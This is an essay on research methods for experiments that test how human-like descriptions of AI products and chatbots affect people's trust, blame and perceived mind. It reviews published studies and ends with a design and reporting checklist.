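Inie and colleagues asked 954 people to choose between pairs of invented products, one described in human-like wording and the other in plain wording. Participants chose the human-like description in 51.0% of 4,985 choices about which product they would trust for themselves, and in 50.9% of 4,968 choices about which would give its users better output. Neither figure differs significantly from 50%.

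Lack of data does not explain this result, since the 95% interval for the first figure would run only from 49.6% to 52.4% if the choices were independent. The forced choice may be a better explanation, because people who strongly prefer one product will pick it however the researchers describe it. In the first of the two studies, 81% of participants trusted the shopping app Shoppr more than its rival, WardrobEase, so wording could affect only the few who were close to undecided.

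An average near 50% can also hide effects in opposite directions. The table combines both studies and shows how often people trusted a product more than its rival, depending on which one had the human-like description.

| Product | Chosen when human-like, with a plain rival | Chosen when plain, with a human-like rival |
|---|---|---|
| re-Commender (restaurants) | 70% | 58% |
| MonAI Maker (personal assistant) | 66% | 55% |
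| AquaSentinel (naval drone) | 44% | 51% |

The preference for human-like wording for the restaurant app and the personal assistant has a p-value of .004, which remains significant after correcting for testing eight pairs. The preference for plain wording for drones came almost entirely from the first study. Inie and colleagues changed the kind of human-like language between the studies (for drones, from words that suggest independent action to biological metaphors), so the difference between the studies may be due to the wording or to chance.

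Even the larger effects don't show that people trust a product more because it seems human, since the two descriptions in a pair always changed together. When the restaurant app had the human-like description, people may have chosen it because the plain wording made the investment app it was paired with sound less useful. Inie and colleagues conclude that the type of product matters more than human-like language itself, and suspect that biological metaphors sounded contrived.

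### "Trustworthy" and "reliable" cars

A single word can also make a machine sound like a person. Many philosophers hold that only something with goodwill or moral understanding can be trustworthy, while any machine that performs consistently is reliable. Dorsch and Deroy tested whether this distinction affects how people judge AI that helps with driving (*The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, 2025). They gave 478 people a definition of either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", then three scenarios about planning, parking and steering that used the same label.

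The researchers had expected the "trustworthy" label to reduce blame. On a five-point scale, blame averaged 3.50 with that label and 3.52 with "reliable" (p = .74), and accountability averaged 3.47 and 3.53 (p = .29). The 95% interval for the difference in blame runs from about −0.10 to 0.14 points, so any effect of the label on blame was small.

The prediction came partly from a pilot study with 43 people, which the researchers also used to choose their sample size. Estimates of an effect vary widely with only about 21 people per group, and an experimenter who plans around one that happens to be too large will recruit too few people. Kane recommends planning for the smallest effect that would matter in practice.

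The label did change two of eight general attitudes. People who read about trustworthy AI thought it would be easier to learn to use (p = .048) and agreed more that such technologies "care about our well-being" (p = .003). Only the second result would remain significant after correcting for eight tests. As Dorsch and Deroy point out, a likely reason for it is that their definition said trustworthy AI "should care about ethical norms", so participants had read a claim about caring as well as a different adjective.

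### Changed content and changed wording

Content made a difference in Hou and colleagues' experiment too. Agreement that humans may lose control of AI fell in every group, because the statements after the reading were more extreme than those before it. The earlier ones included that AI can influence people's opinions, and the later ones that humans may become unable to turn it off. But the size of the fall depended on what people had read:

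| Text | Change in agreement (five-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Warnings about AI | −0.14 |
| Language models, human-like | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain | −0.69 |

Changing the topic from language models to recommendation systems made an average difference of about 0.37 points. Changing the wording made a difference of 0.12 points for one topic and 0.06 points in the opposite direction for the other. It makes sense that people find a takeover less plausible after reading several pages about film recommendations.

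The companion video in Chen and colleagues' experiments changed content as well as wording. Viewers heard that a model can be a friend who cares, which gave them a reason to think it understands feelings, whereas changing "the model outputs an answer" to "the model answers" gives readers no new information about the model. Readers also know that people say a printer "refuses" to print, so they can take a human-like verb as a figure of speech more easily than a five-minute argument for companionship. Most of Hou and colleagues' participants had probably met such verbs many times already, since 89% had used a chatbot.

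The experiments also measured different outcomes, which may explain their different results as much as the difference between content and wording does. Chen and colleagues asked about mental capacities, which were the subject of the companion message. The experiments on wording mostly asked about trust, blame, jobs and safety, which are only indirectly related to whether a machine has a mind. Chen and colleagues also measured how often people relied on a model's answers, an equally indirect outcome, and the videos made no significant overall difference to it. Human-like verbs might therefore raise perceived mind a little without anyone having measured it.

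It is also unclear how the companion message works. Chen and colleagues suggest that it may make the models seem more human in general, which then changes beliefs about their capacities, or that it may change beliefs about only particular capacities. Ratings of physical capacities such as tiredness did not change, which fits the second explanation, but this is weak evidence because those ratings showed a floor effect.

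An experimenter could separate the effects of content and wording by varying both in the description of Pellin. Half of the participants would read that the pharmacy offers it as a companion for people managing a long illness, and half that it offers it as a tool for checking medicines. Within each half, the description would say either that Pellin "thinks about" questions or that it "processes" them. Everyone would rate how much of a mind Pellin has, and then how much it is to blame for the same mistake. With 180 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could detect effects of about d = 0.2 for content and for wording. It could detect a larger effect of wording for the companion than for the tool only if the two effects differed by about 0.4.

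## Ruling out other explanations of an effect

Suppose people who read the human-like description of Pellin blame it more, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. Because the experimenter assigned the descriptions at random, something in the wording caused the difference. The wording may have led readers to see a mind in Pellin, but it may instead have made Pellin seem like a better product or let readers guess what the experimenter hoped to find. The experimenter can also create a difference afterwards by removing the wrong people from the data.

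### Echoes and demand characteristics

In the human-like version of Joo's third study, participants read that an AI called Tony had "situational awareness" and could "make intentional decisions". In the manipulation check, they rated how far the AI was aware of what was happening around it, could plan its actions and could make intentional decisions. The first and third of these agency questions repeat the description. Participants also rated whether the AI had a personality, and this group had read that Tony was a fun-loving guitarist. They could have given high ratings by recalling the description, even if they had no opinion about AI.

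Echoing probably doesn't fully explain the higher agency ratings. The description of Tony raised them by 0.74 points on the seven-point scale. In Joo's second study, Tay's biography raised them by 0.81 points, although it mentioned hobbies and a dog instead of awareness or intentions. If people had mostly repeated what they read, the description of Tony should have had the larger effect. The comparison is loose, though, because the stories and participants differed and the biography group also read that Tay "determined" who got vaccinated.

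If a human-like description raises ratings only for the capacities it mentions, participants may just be repeating the text. Researchers can check for this by asking about capacities that the description leaves out. Chen and colleagues did this when they reran their analysis without the capacities mentioned in the companion video. The human-like description of Pellin mentions thinking and remembering, so researchers could ask participants whether Pellin notices that a customer is confused.

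Demand characteristics are a different problem, because they require participants to guess the hypothesis and then help confirm it. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) tested whether people do this. They repeated five well-known experiments in online surveys with more than 12,000 people, and told a random selection of participants what the researchers expected to find. In one experiment, people said whether they would allow a white supremacist group to hold a rally, after reading a description that either emphasized free speech or did not.

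Among participants who were told nothing about the purpose, 33% picked the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven, about twice the rate of random guessing. Telling participants the hypothesis raised this figure by 14 percentage points in the rally experiment and 19 in an experiment on partisan news, but did not make the experiments' effects larger. The effects also did not shift as predicted when the researchers told some participants to expect one result and others the opposite. A 25-cent bonus for confirming the hypothesis sometimes changed the results of a single experiment, but made no detectable difference on average.

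Mummolo and Peterson suggest that participants find it hard to help the researcher by giving answers that fit the hypothesis. A participant who sees only one version of a vignette has to imagine the other and work out which answer would produce the expected difference. Many participants also pay too little attention to try. These results support using simple vignettes and suggest that elaborate cover stories are often unnecessary.

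The defense may be weaker for chatbots. The five experiments mostly concerned matters such as war, welfare and free speech, on which many people already have opinions. Fewer people have a settled view on whether a pharmacy's chatbot can form intentions, so a hint could influence them more. Telling participants the hypothesis also doesn't test whether they are just repeating the description they read. An experimenter worried about demand can use the same method with Pellin by telling a random half of the participants that the study is about human-like language and blame. If the effect of the description is clearly larger in that half, participants are able and willing to change their answers to fit the hypothesis.

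### What else the description implies

Readers use what they learn about a thing to guess the rest. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, demonstrated this with a story about an unnamed country developing nuclear weapons. They told some of their 3,080 American participants that the country was a democracy and others that it was not, then asked about ten things the label was not supposed to change. In the simplest version of the story, the groups differed on all ten. People who read "democracy" were more likely to think the country was rich, mostly white, mostly Christian and allied with the United States. If they were also less willing to attack it, any of these beliefs could have been the reason.

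Such questions are called placebo tests because the experimenter hopes to find no effect. Dafoe and colleagues propose choosing them on the assumption that readers have a fairly realistic idea of which features tend to occur together, and update their beliefs accordingly. The experimenter should therefore consider which real chatbots companies describe as thinking. These are probably the newer, more expensive and more independent ones, so the placebo questions for Pellin should cover its accuracy, its price and whether a pharmacist supervises it.

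*Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* provides direct evidence that people draw moral conclusions from an AI's apparent skill. In it, Myers and Everett report nine studies with 3,895 people in Britain. The table shows average ratings, on seven-point scales, from three of their pilot studies.

| What participants read | Perceived intelligence | Perceived morality |
|---|---|---|
| Experts doubt or expect that AI will match humans | 4.21 or 6.13 | 2.57 or 3.20 |
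| An AI called OmegaAI fails or succeeds at designing a vaccine | 3.60 or 5.42 | 2.72 or 3.65 |
| OmegaAI before and after a breakthrough in its intelligence | 4.92 and 5.87 | 3.22 and 3.46 |

In each study, morality ratings rose by between a quarter and a half as much as intelligence ratings. If the human-like description made Pellin seem half a point more intelligent, it might make Pellin seem roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points more moral. This estimate is rough because the relationship may not be linear. But human-like wording often has effects of about this size, so a small difference in apparent intelligence could explain such an effect.

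The descriptions in these pilot studies also conveyed more than how intelligent the AI was. Myers and Everett point out that an AI that designs a vaccine is useful as well as intelligent, so they switched to more general descriptions. In the first study, the experts' doubts included the claim that AI repeats words "without really understanding". The experts were therefore denying that AI has a mind as well as that it is intelligent, so it is hard to say which denial lowered the morality ratings.

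The later studies are more convincing. In three of them, participants read that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve goals, whatever those goals were. They still expected a more intelligent AI to understand moral rules better and to care more about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. Philosophers who defend the "orthogonality thesis" hold that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent machine could have terrible goals. Participants evidently didn't reason this way, whether or not the thesis is true.

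An impression of skill could raise or lower blame. Readers may think that a more intelligent Pellin should have known better, or that it meant well and made an honest mistake. An experimenter who finds no difference in blame therefore can't assume that the two descriptions suggested equal skill.

Whether to control for apparent intelligence depends on what the experiment is testing. An experimenter who wants to isolate perceived feeling should try to remove every hint of intelligence, but one who wants to know whether perceived agency affects blame shouldn't, because planning and memory are part of the agency dimension of mind perception. Experimenters need to decide which they are testing before writing the descriptions, because otherwise almost any result can count as an effect of "seeing a mind".

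Dafoe and colleagues compared three remedies. Asking participants to treat the story as a general case, not a particular country in the news, did not help. Stating further details, such as the country's trade and alliances, reduced the differences in beliefs about those details and closely related ones, but not about religion or wealth. The best remedy was to put a chance event in the story. The country was a fragile democracy whose president was shot, and either he survived and it stayed a democracy, or he died and the army took over. Because luck decided the outcome, participants could infer much less from it about what kind of country this was.

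It is hard to invent a chance event for Pellin. Suppose a software company had a human-like chatbot and a more mechanical one, and drew lots to decide which pharmacy got which. Readers would have no reason to think that the pharmacy with the human-like chatbot was richer or more careful. But they could still think that the human-like chatbot was better at its job, because the lottery doesn't determine how skilled each chatbot is. Dafoe and colleagues had a similar problem with race, since no believable lottery could change a person's race and nothing else.

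Stating the chatbot's accuracy is more practical, but it also has a drawback. If people think a chatbot with a mind is more accurate, and blame it more for that reason, then stating its accuracy removes part of the effect that human-like descriptions have in daily life. The experimenter could tell only half of the participants how accurate the chatbot is. A much smaller effect in that half would suggest that apparent accuracy contributes to the effect.

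A conclusion can be right even if the experiment fails a placebo test. In the nuclear weapons experiment, people were less willing to attack a democracy in all three versions of the story, and the estimated effect was slightly larger in the version with the shooting. The simple vignette gave the right general answer despite its flaws, but nobody could have known that without the better version.

### Dropping people who fail a check

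Removing participants who fail a manipulation check can bias the results, because the description itself influences who fails. Researchers often remove them anyway, reasoning that a description can't affect people who didn't take it in. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, reviewed 75 experimental articles from three leading political science journals. About a quarter dropped or selected cases using something measured after the experiment had begun to affect people.

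An invented example shows how excluding participants can create an apparent effect when the descriptions have none. Suppose 100 people read each description of Pellin. In each group, 50 people readily see minds in machines and rate Pellin's blame at 3 out of 7, while 50 skeptics rate it at 1. The wording changes nobody's rating. The experimenter then asks whether Pellin thinks about customers' questions, and drops anyone whose answer doesn't match the description they read. In the human-like group, 20 skeptics are dropped because they say no chatbot thinks. In the machine-like group, 20 of the people who readily see minds in machines are dropped because they say Pellin does think.

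| Average blame | Human-like description | Machine-like description | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| After dropping those who failed | 2.25 | 1.75 | 0.50 |

The same number of people failed in each group, but that doesn't rule out other explanations of the effect, because different kinds of people failed.

Something similar happens in real data. Montgomery and colleagues had participants read a short biography of a Colorado judge. Half also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee, which lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. But when the researchers looked only at people who, after reading, placed the judge's politics close to their own, the same information appeared to raise support by 0.26 points.

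The endorsement had made the judge look more conservative, so people who felt close to her after reading about it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without reading about it. The analysis was therefore comparing conservatives with centrists. In Varaine (2023), *How Dropping Subjects Who Failed Manipulation Checks Can Bias Your Results*, participants read an invented news story about economic decline or prosperity. When those who failed the manipulation check were dropped, the results seemed to confirm a hypothesis that was probably false.

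Joo dropped nine of the 110 people recruited for the third study because they failed the manipulation check, and doesn't say which description they had read. In the worst case, all nine had read about Tony and would have given the AI the minimum share of the responsibility, 1%. If there were about 50 others in that group, the AI's average share would have been 8.8% instead of 10.2%, and the difference between the groups about 3 percentage points instead of 4.4. This case is unlikely, but the result is so close to the threshold for significance that even a milder imbalance could matter.

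The safest course is to analyze everyone who received a description. Removing participants who click at random makes an experiment more sensitive, but the experimenter should identify them with an attention test before the description, when the wording can't yet have affected anyone. A test on the description itself is still useful if the experimenter reports the results for each group and doesn't use them to choose whom to analyze.

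### Whether seeing a mind caused the blame

A human-like description can raise both perceived mind and blame without the first causing the second. The experimenter randomized the description, but participants formed their own views of Pellin's mind. As in an ordinary survey, people who see more of a mind in it also differ in other ways, and those differences could affect blame.

A mediation analysis can't solve this problem, as the invented equations below show. "Description" is 1 for the human-like version and 0 for the machine-like one. "Habit" is a person's general tendency to rate machines highly, which nobody measured.

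perceived mind = 0.5 × description + habit + noise

blame = 0.3 × description + habit + other noise

Perceived mind does not appear in the second equation, so it has no effect on blame. The description raises blame by 0.3 points in some other way, perhaps by making Pellin seem more skilled. Habit and both kinds of noise are independent, and each has a standard deviation of 1.

The analysis first estimates correctly that the description raises perceived mind by 0.5 points. It then compares people who read the same description. Half of the variation in their perceived-mind ratings comes from habit, so someone who rates Pellin's mind one point higher will, on average, be half a point higher in habit and therefore give half a point more blame. Multiplying the two figures (0.5 × 0.5) attributes 0.25 of the 0.30-point effect to perceived mind, more than 80%, when the true amount is zero. A larger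 sample would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

Controlling for a variable that the treatment has changed causes the same problem. When Montgomery and colleagues controlled for how close people felt to the judge's politics, the effect of Trump's endorsement shrank from −0.21 to −0.06 and was no longer significant. The endorsement may have worked almost entirely by changing how people saw the judge's politics, but this analysis can't establish that, because it again compares different kinds of people.

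Researchers can test some rival explanations directly. In the second study, Joo asked how much participants liked, trusted and felt threatened by the AI, and found no significant difference between the descriptions. So the increase in blame probably did not come from Tay's biography making the AI much less likable. But Joo did not ask how skilled or independent the AI seemed, and these are the more obvious rival explanations.

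An experimenter can test a suspected cause by trying to block it. Half of the people who read each description of Pellin could also read that its developers had tested it and found no awareness or understanding. If "thinks about it" raises blame only among people who haven't read this statement, perceived mind is a plausible cause. If it raises blame equally in both halves, and the statement did lower perceived mind, something else is causing the increase. The statement may also make Pellin seem less capable, so its effects need to be checked with placebo questions too.

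Researchers can also raise perceived mind in several ways that have different side effects. Describing Pellin with verbs of thinking may make it seem skilled, a message about companionship may make it seem kind, and a conversation in which it says that it felt hurt may do neither. If all three raise blame roughly in proportion to how much they raise perceived mind, skill alone cannot easily explain the pattern.

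Another method, instrumental-variable estimation, avoids comparing people by their own ratings. Suppose the human-like description increases the share of people who believe Pellin thinks from 20% to 60%, and raises average blame by 0.2 points. If the description affects blame only by changing this belief, and makes nobody less likely to hold it, then the belief raises blame by an average of 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or 0.5 points, among the people the description convinced. Dafoe and colleagues use this method and argue that mediation analysis generally needs assumptions that are at least as strong and harder to check. But the calculation fails if the description also suggests skill, so information equivalence is still needed.

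### The order of the questions

Asking people whether Pellin has intentions may give them an idea that hadn't occurred to them, which may then influence how much they blame it. Joo doesn't say whether participants rated the AI's mind before or after assigning responsibility, so readers can't judge whether this happened in that study.

Everyone answers the same questions, however, so a question that raises blame equally in both groups doesn't change the difference between them. It distorts the result only if its effect depends on which description people read. The question might prompt readers of the machine-like description to consider intentions, which the other readers had already done, and the difference in blame would shrink. Or it might draw attention to the words "thinks about it" in the human-like description, which people had skimmed, and the difference would grow.

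Experimenters face a related choice when they want to know whose judgments a description changes. They might expect Pellin's wording to have more effect on people who generally see minds in machines. Asking about this tendency beforehand may make all participants think about machine minds, but if experimenters ask afterwards, the description can affect the answers. *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) shows that, without further assumptions, neither order can establish even whether the description has more or less effect on such people than on others.

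Their example is an experiment in Kenya, in which people heard a politician's speech with or without an appeal about land. The original researchers asked a random half of the participants before the speech how secure their own land was, and asked the other half afterwards. In both halves, the appeal seemed to work better on people who felt insecure about their land, but with fewer than 200 people in each half, the difference was significant only when the halves were combined. Randomizing the order lets researchers check whether the two estimates agree, though agreement between such small groups is weak reassurance.

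Question order often seems to matter little. Dafoe and colleagues randomized the order of their questions about attacking the country and about its background, and detected no relevant effect. Blackwell and colleagues cite two other recent studies that found similar results wherever the questions appeared, but they caution against assuming this holds for every topic. For Pellin, the experimenter can ask about people's general tendency to see minds in machines in a separate survey a week earlier, and randomize the order of the questions about Pellin's own mind and about its blame.

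### One name and one incident

Joo's third study used one AI name, one biography and one incident, so its result strictly applies only to an AI named Tony, described as a guitarist, that exposed a three-year-old to violent videos. Another biography or a milder incident might have produced a larger effect, or none.

In Joo's first study, the link between perceived mind and the AI's responsibility was stronger in a story about discrimination against people with disabilities than in the other four stories, but it remained when Joo left that story out. The study was correlational, so it doesn't show that describing an AI as human-like has an equally stable effect across incidents.

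Recruiting more people can't solve this problem. Suppose the human-like wording raises blame for Pellin by 0.2 points on average over all the mistakes a pharmacy chatbot might make, but the effect varies between mistakes with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the effects follow a bell curve, the wording would lower blame for about one mistake in four. An experimenter who happened to test one of those on a million people would be certain of a result that is wrong for most other mistakes. With 12 randomly chosen mistakes, the standard error due to the choice of mistakes falls to 0.3 ÷ √12, or about 0.09.

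The experimenter could therefore write a dozen incidents, from wrong opening hours to a fatal dose, and give each participant one at random. The analysis has to let the effect of the wording differ between incidents. Joo's main analysis of the five stories let only the overall level of blame differ. This accounts for some incidents being worse than others, but it can make the general conclusion look more certain than it is.

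A name can also suggest things the experimenter didn't intend. In a test based on an earlier study of attitudes to welfare, Dafoe and colleagues gave applicants names such as Emily or Latoya, which suggest different races. Even when participants also read an assessment of the applicant's work, the name affected their guesses about whether the applicant had grown up poor. An invented name like Pellin is less likely to do this, but a reader may still associate it with a brand or a relative. Using five or six names makes it less likely that one such association explains the result.

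A single incident is enough to show that wording *can* affect blame, and two descriptions are easier to match carefully than twenty. If one detail of a story might be causing the effect, a second story that changes that detail may test this better than a dozen random ones. Dafoe and colleagues worried that their results might reflect readers' sympathy for a president who had survived a shooting. They wrote another version in which the target was a dictator, whose death led to democracy. Readers again showed less support for attacking a democracy, so sympathy for the survivor could not explain the results.

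### Belief and make-believe

A reader can say that Sherlock Holmes is clever without believing that he exists. Participants may answer questions about Pellin in the same way, especially since most will realize that the experimenter invented it. They almost have to treat Joo's description of Tony as fiction, because it says that an algorithm plays the guitar in its spare time. If they say that Tony has a personality, they may be reporting a fact about the story.

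Some philosophers think people treat real chatbots like this too. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) argues that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless but have meaning within a game of make-believe. In *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, Krueger and Roberts (2024) extend the idea to what users imagine a chatbot is doing while they are away. Tom Roberts argues that chatbots are interactive fictional characters in a 2026 paper described in Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*. This would explain why people can feel affection for a chatbot yet have few qualms about wiping its memory or switching it off.

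Roberts offers a philosophical argument for this, not data on users, although Neuroscience News presents it as something that a study "shows". The same behavior also has other explanations. People may sincerely believe that a chatbot thinks but doubt that it can suffer, or assume that resetting it does no harm. Others may know that a chatbot has no mind but refuse to delete it because they are attached to it, as they might keep an old toy. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) accepts that the comparison with fiction is illuminating but argues that it doesn't settle ethical worries such as emotional dependence, which can develop even when someone enters the relationship as a game.

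Make-believe by participants is a problem only if the experiment's conclusion is about what they believe. Myers and Everett asked participants to "suppose" that the experts' assessment of OmegaAI was correct. That suits their purpose, because they wanted to know what people infer from intelligence, and someone can draw an inference from a premise without believing it. The same instruction would work much less well in a study of whether advertising convinces customers that chatbots have minds.

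To tell whether participants believe the description or are playing along, the experimenter can ask how much Pellin understands "in the story", and then whether any chatbot available today understands anything in that sense. If the human-like description changes only the first answer, participants may have been playing along. But they might also sincerely believe that Pellin is unusual, so the experimenter should also ask whether a chatbot like Pellin could exist. Describing a real chatbot that participants can then use would leave less room for pretending, but what they already know about that chatbot could affect their answers.

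A choice with real consequences can also help show whether participants believe a chatbot has a mind or treat it as fiction. For example, participants who have just talked to a chatbot could either keep a small payment or spend it to stop the researchers from deleting the chatbot. Few people would pay to protect something they regard as fictional, but some might do so out of sentiment, and others might keep the money even though they believe the chatbot has a mind. The choice is therefore most informative when researchers also ask participants why they made it.

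### A checklist

Before collecting data:

- Decide which beliefs count as seeing a mind, and which ones, such as skill or independence, the two descriptions should leave alone.
- Write placebo questions about the beliefs that should not change, and try them in a pretest.
- Include check questions about capacities that neither description mentions.
- Put any attention test that will exclude people before the description.
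- Use several names and incidents, assigned at random, unless the question is only whether wording can ever matter.
- Vary the order of the questions about mind and blame, or put them to separate groups.
- Ask separately about the story and about real chatbots.
- Register the main comparison, the exclusion rules and the sample size in advance.

When reporting the results:

- Print both descriptions and all the questions in full, in the order in which participants saw them.
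- Give the main result for everyone who received a description, and the number of people excluded from each group.
- Report the placebo questions even if they went badly, and say in which direction they probably bias the result.
- Show the effect for each incident as well as the average.
- Attribute the effect to the description. Attribute it to perceived mind only if the design tested that separately, and not on the strength of a mediation analysis alone.
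- Name the kinds of chatbot, harm and participant to which the result applies.
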